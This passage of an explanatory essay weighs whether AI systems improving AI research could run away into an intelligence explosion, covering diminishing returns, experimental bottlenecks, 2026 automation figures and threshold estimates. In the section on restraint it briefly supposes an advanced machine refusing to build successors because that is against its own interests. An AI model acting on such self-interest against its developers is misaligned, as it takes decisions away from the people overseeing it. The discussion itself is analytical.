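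The machines' thinking speed does not affect r, so it cannot turn a fading case into an accelerating one. But if the machines in the fading case start out a million times faster, their first ten doublings take nine hours instead of 1,023 years, the next ten take about a year, and the ten after that take over a thousand years. Outsiders would see software become a million times more efficient in about a year and then almost stop improving. Chalmers similarly wrote that speed could produce some of the effects of an explosion even if returns diminish. But this burst would happen only if the machines never had to wait for anything.

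The model also keeps r constant, though there is no good reason to expect that over many doublings. Thorstad cites a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve of this kind to the world's population. The curve reached infinity in 2026. Population growth had sped up for much of the century, but it then slowed.

### Ideas that become harder to find

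Walsh, as Yampolskiy quotes him, argued that a new field often has many easy improvements at first, but further improvement becomes very difficult. An AI system might improve itself infinitely many times while its total gain stayed below some limit.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He gives figures from several fields:

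- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, according to a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chip makers kept to Moore's law only by putting far more labour and money into research.

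He argues that machines could not escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. The one exception he grants is that human researchers slow down partly because they have to master more and more existing knowledge, which would be easier for machines.

The semiconductor figure is weaker evidence against a runaway than it looks. Research effort rose eighteen-fold over 43 years, which is about four doublings. Over the same period, Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, gives more than 21 doublings of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of the transistor count, so r in the model was about 5. Research productivity can fall steeply while the returns stay far above the threshold, because whether they exceed it depends on how fast the research gets harder relative to how fast its output grows.

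This does not save the argument for a speed explosion. Since about 2005, adding transistors to chips has not made their clocks faster, and a machine that designs chips has to wait for a factory to make them. Thorstad also cites forecasts that Moore's law will end this decade or has already ended, so past returns may not last. But the eighteen-fold fall alone cannot settle whether faster machine researchers would start a runaway, and the figures for drugs and crops come from fields whose products do not themselves do research.

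Yampolskiy replied to Walsh with a fact from mathematics: diminishing gains can still add up without limit. The series

1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …

grows past any number, although its terms shrink towards zero. Walsh could answer with 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never gets past 2. Both series begin with the same two terms, so a few early rounds of self-improvement would hardly show which of them AI research follows.

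Yampolskiy's series also grows extremely slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If each term stands for one generation of machines and each generation takes two years, passing 10 would take nearly 25,000 years. Machines that think a thousand times faster would need about 25 years. His reply therefore shows that Walsh's conclusion is not certain, but it gives no reason to expect anything sudden unless the machines are also very fast.

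He also suggested that a system's later discoveries might become more valuable as the system improves, and concluded that returns are as likely to hold up as to diminish. He offered no evidence for this, and he had written in an earlier paper, which he quotes, that diminishing returns set in quickly.

### Steps that thought cannot hurry

A research project might take a hundred days, with ninety spent reading, thinking and writing code and ten spent waiting for experiments to finish. If the researchers think ten times faster, the ninety days shrink to nine and the project takes 19 days, about five times as fast. At a hundred times the speed, it takes 10.9 days. Even infinitely fast thought would leave the ten days of waiting, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

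Engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits programs that cannot run entirely in parallel. Thorstad takes his version from Philippe Aghion and other economists, and stresses that a single slow step is enough to hold back the whole process. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power stations. People may find ways to speed these up, but he thinks it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

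Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, criticised singularity forecasts for "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his view, a superhuman mind could not cure ageing just by thinking about what biologists already know. It would also need experiments on living things, which take time however clever the experimenter is.

The criticism applies strongly to biology but less to AI research, where most experiments consist of training models on computers. Faster chips speed up these experiments as well as the machine researchers' thinking. But if the number and speed of the chips stay fixed, each chip used to run a researcher is unavailable for testing its ideas.

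Human approval can also be a slow step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint. Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law.

The tenfold limit assumes a faster researcher would run the same experiments as a slower one. With months of subjective time before each test, a fast researcher could drop the tests least likely to work or design smaller ones that answer the same question. The limit therefore depends on how much experimentation thought can replace. If careful thought cut the ten days of waiting to one, the limit would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

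### Whether thought can replace computing power

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is greater than one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is less than one, the scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other is added.

Suppose that thought and computing power matter equally at the start, and that thought increases a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. In the standard formula, σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is 2, effective research increases about thirtyfold. If σ is ½, effective research does not quite double, and even infinite thought could only double it.

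Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, that would suggest they could use it in place of people. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.6% more computing per employee.

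Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones instead of counting operations. New ideas may need testing at that scale, and the best models have grown so fast that each such test has become more expensive, even as operations have become cheaper. With this measure, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thought without extra experiments produces no progress.

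If the estimate of σ above one is right, a runaway could happen on fixed hardware provided the returns to research are high enough. If the estimate below one is right, it could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find as the software improved that human researchers alone could start it, a condition Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Their data cannot show which of these results is right. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no figures for research computing at each company. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year took 90% of its research and development computing, nine times as much as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the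 results, which depend on changes over time. But if the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

There is still some reason to take that second estimate seriously. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, allowing for the size of the models should not have changed the answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, so small experiments would have understated it. If many good ideas are like this, machine researchers with few chips could think for centuries without learning which of their ideas work.

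### What AI contributed to research in 2026

AI companies now report how much of their own research AI systems do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026, with a scale from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

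In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg's Ghaffary called these figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real gain may be larger because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller because people still have to supervise.

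Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard way to make such measurements and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI can introduce errors.

Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup was more modest. In its August risk report, the company described its research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's later study found Anthropic's models improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This does not necessarily contradict the company's estimate, because models can improve faster for reasons other than faster research, such as more computing power. Naam's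 figures for real research tasks inside OpenAI suggest less acceleration.

#### Surveys and spending

Other estimates come from asking researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Anthropic's staff estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey gave figures between 1.4 and 2. Such answers are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and people's difficulty in judging their own gains. A 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

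The review also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. This is an important correction to the simple model, in which machines do everything from the start, because partial automation can also raise research output as long as the remaining human steps don't limit it.

Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the daily cost of coding agents for the median researcher rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI's willingness to pay this suggests that the agents are useful, but the company is also using far more input, so some increase in output would follow even if the models had not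 improved.

#### Tests of research ability

CORE-Bench, a public test, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which result would be worth having. Anthropic also compared AI with human researchers at making decisions during research. Models from 2025 did better half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

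A test by METR comes closer to measuring new discoveries. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the improved code and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, but their contributions were small.

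Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain results like this by comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot clears those quickly, and then more hours add little. This resembles Thorstad's pond, but the limit depends on the agent as well as the problem, so a better model might reach new improvements. Progress would then come in bursts as new models appeared. The contest is also a hard test for the agents, since dozens of people had already found the easy improvements.

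All this evidence is incomplete. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that test results may not reflect how much research companies automate, and propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, and concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

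### An estimate of the threshold

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, tries to measure how close this feedback is to sustaining itself without more people or chips. The condition is a product of three quantities:

(returns to research) × (gain in research from better AI) × (gain in AI from better software) > 1

The returns to research are the r of the simple model. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of staff and the supply of chips, so the estimate is

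r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1,

exactly on the threshold. The economists measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling the efficiency of the software adds about seven points. If r is 1, the feedback sustains itself only if those seven points at least triple the amount of effective research, which takes a gain of about 15% per point.

Nobody has measured the gain directly, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI tools gave researchers no clear benefit. If the staff's reported fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point was worth

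4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9%. At that rate, tripling the software's efficiency does not even double the research, and a runaway would fade. The economists think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold gain, each point would be worth only about 4%.

That seems to leave a comfortable margin, but the threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of that differ widely. Anson Ho's best guess is that software becomes ten times as efficient each year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests 2.5 times a year for the largest models, which would make r about 0.8 and raise the threshold to about 18%. The best-supported reading is still that the feedback falls short of the threshold, because exceeding it requires both the fastest estimate of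 progress and an inflated survey figure.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point is probably rising. The economists note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call their numbers very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Benjamin Todd reached a similar view of the present by a different method. His *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviews several months of data and concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration.

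#### Money for more chips

The argument so far assumes a fixed number of chips, but better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more of them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. More chips let researchers run more experiments and train larger models, so this second feedback loop weakens the objection that slow steps in research limit progress.

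Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated such loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). When AI fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation spread quickly enough. The simulation usefully shows how little automation the result requires outside software. But it assumes full automation of software research, which no company has come near. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked without people.

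A company also has to earn or borrow money, order chips and build data centres, and each of these steps takes months or years, however fast its machine researchers think. A runaway that depended on this loop would look more like the soft takeoff that Vinge associated with Kurzweil than the hundred-hour one Vinge himself described.

### A runaway in some abilities only

The feedback requires only that machines become better at improving AI. Chalmers saw that this ability might grow explosively while others lagged behind. Machines might, for example, keep getting better at programming without getting equally better at solving scientific or social problems. He suspected that enough abilities would improve together to make the result interesting, but called this an open question.

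*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Work in much of mathematics and software would speed up because programs can check the answers, but work on vaguer tasks might not. A machine that was superhuman only at checkable tasks would fall short of Vinge's definition, but it might still find a way for machines to learn from very little experience, which could spread the gains to other tasks.

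Uneven abilities can also stop the feedback. Suppose two processes each take half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, the total falls only by half. Some improvements also have natural limits: code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. In both cases the acceleration is temporary unless the machines also learn to improve whatever is holding them back.

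### Deciding against it

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious technical obstacle, but he thought a more likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build more intelligent successors. An advanced machine might conclude, for instance, that creating a successor was against its own interests.

Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Ghaffary reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both urged slower development in September, though they disagreed about how to achieve it. President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

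Vinge's step 3 implies that such restraint will not last, because whoever slows down gives rivals an advantage. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of machines with human or greater intelligence, they agreed that it would not, because trying to prevent it would only make a foreign power more likely to build them first.
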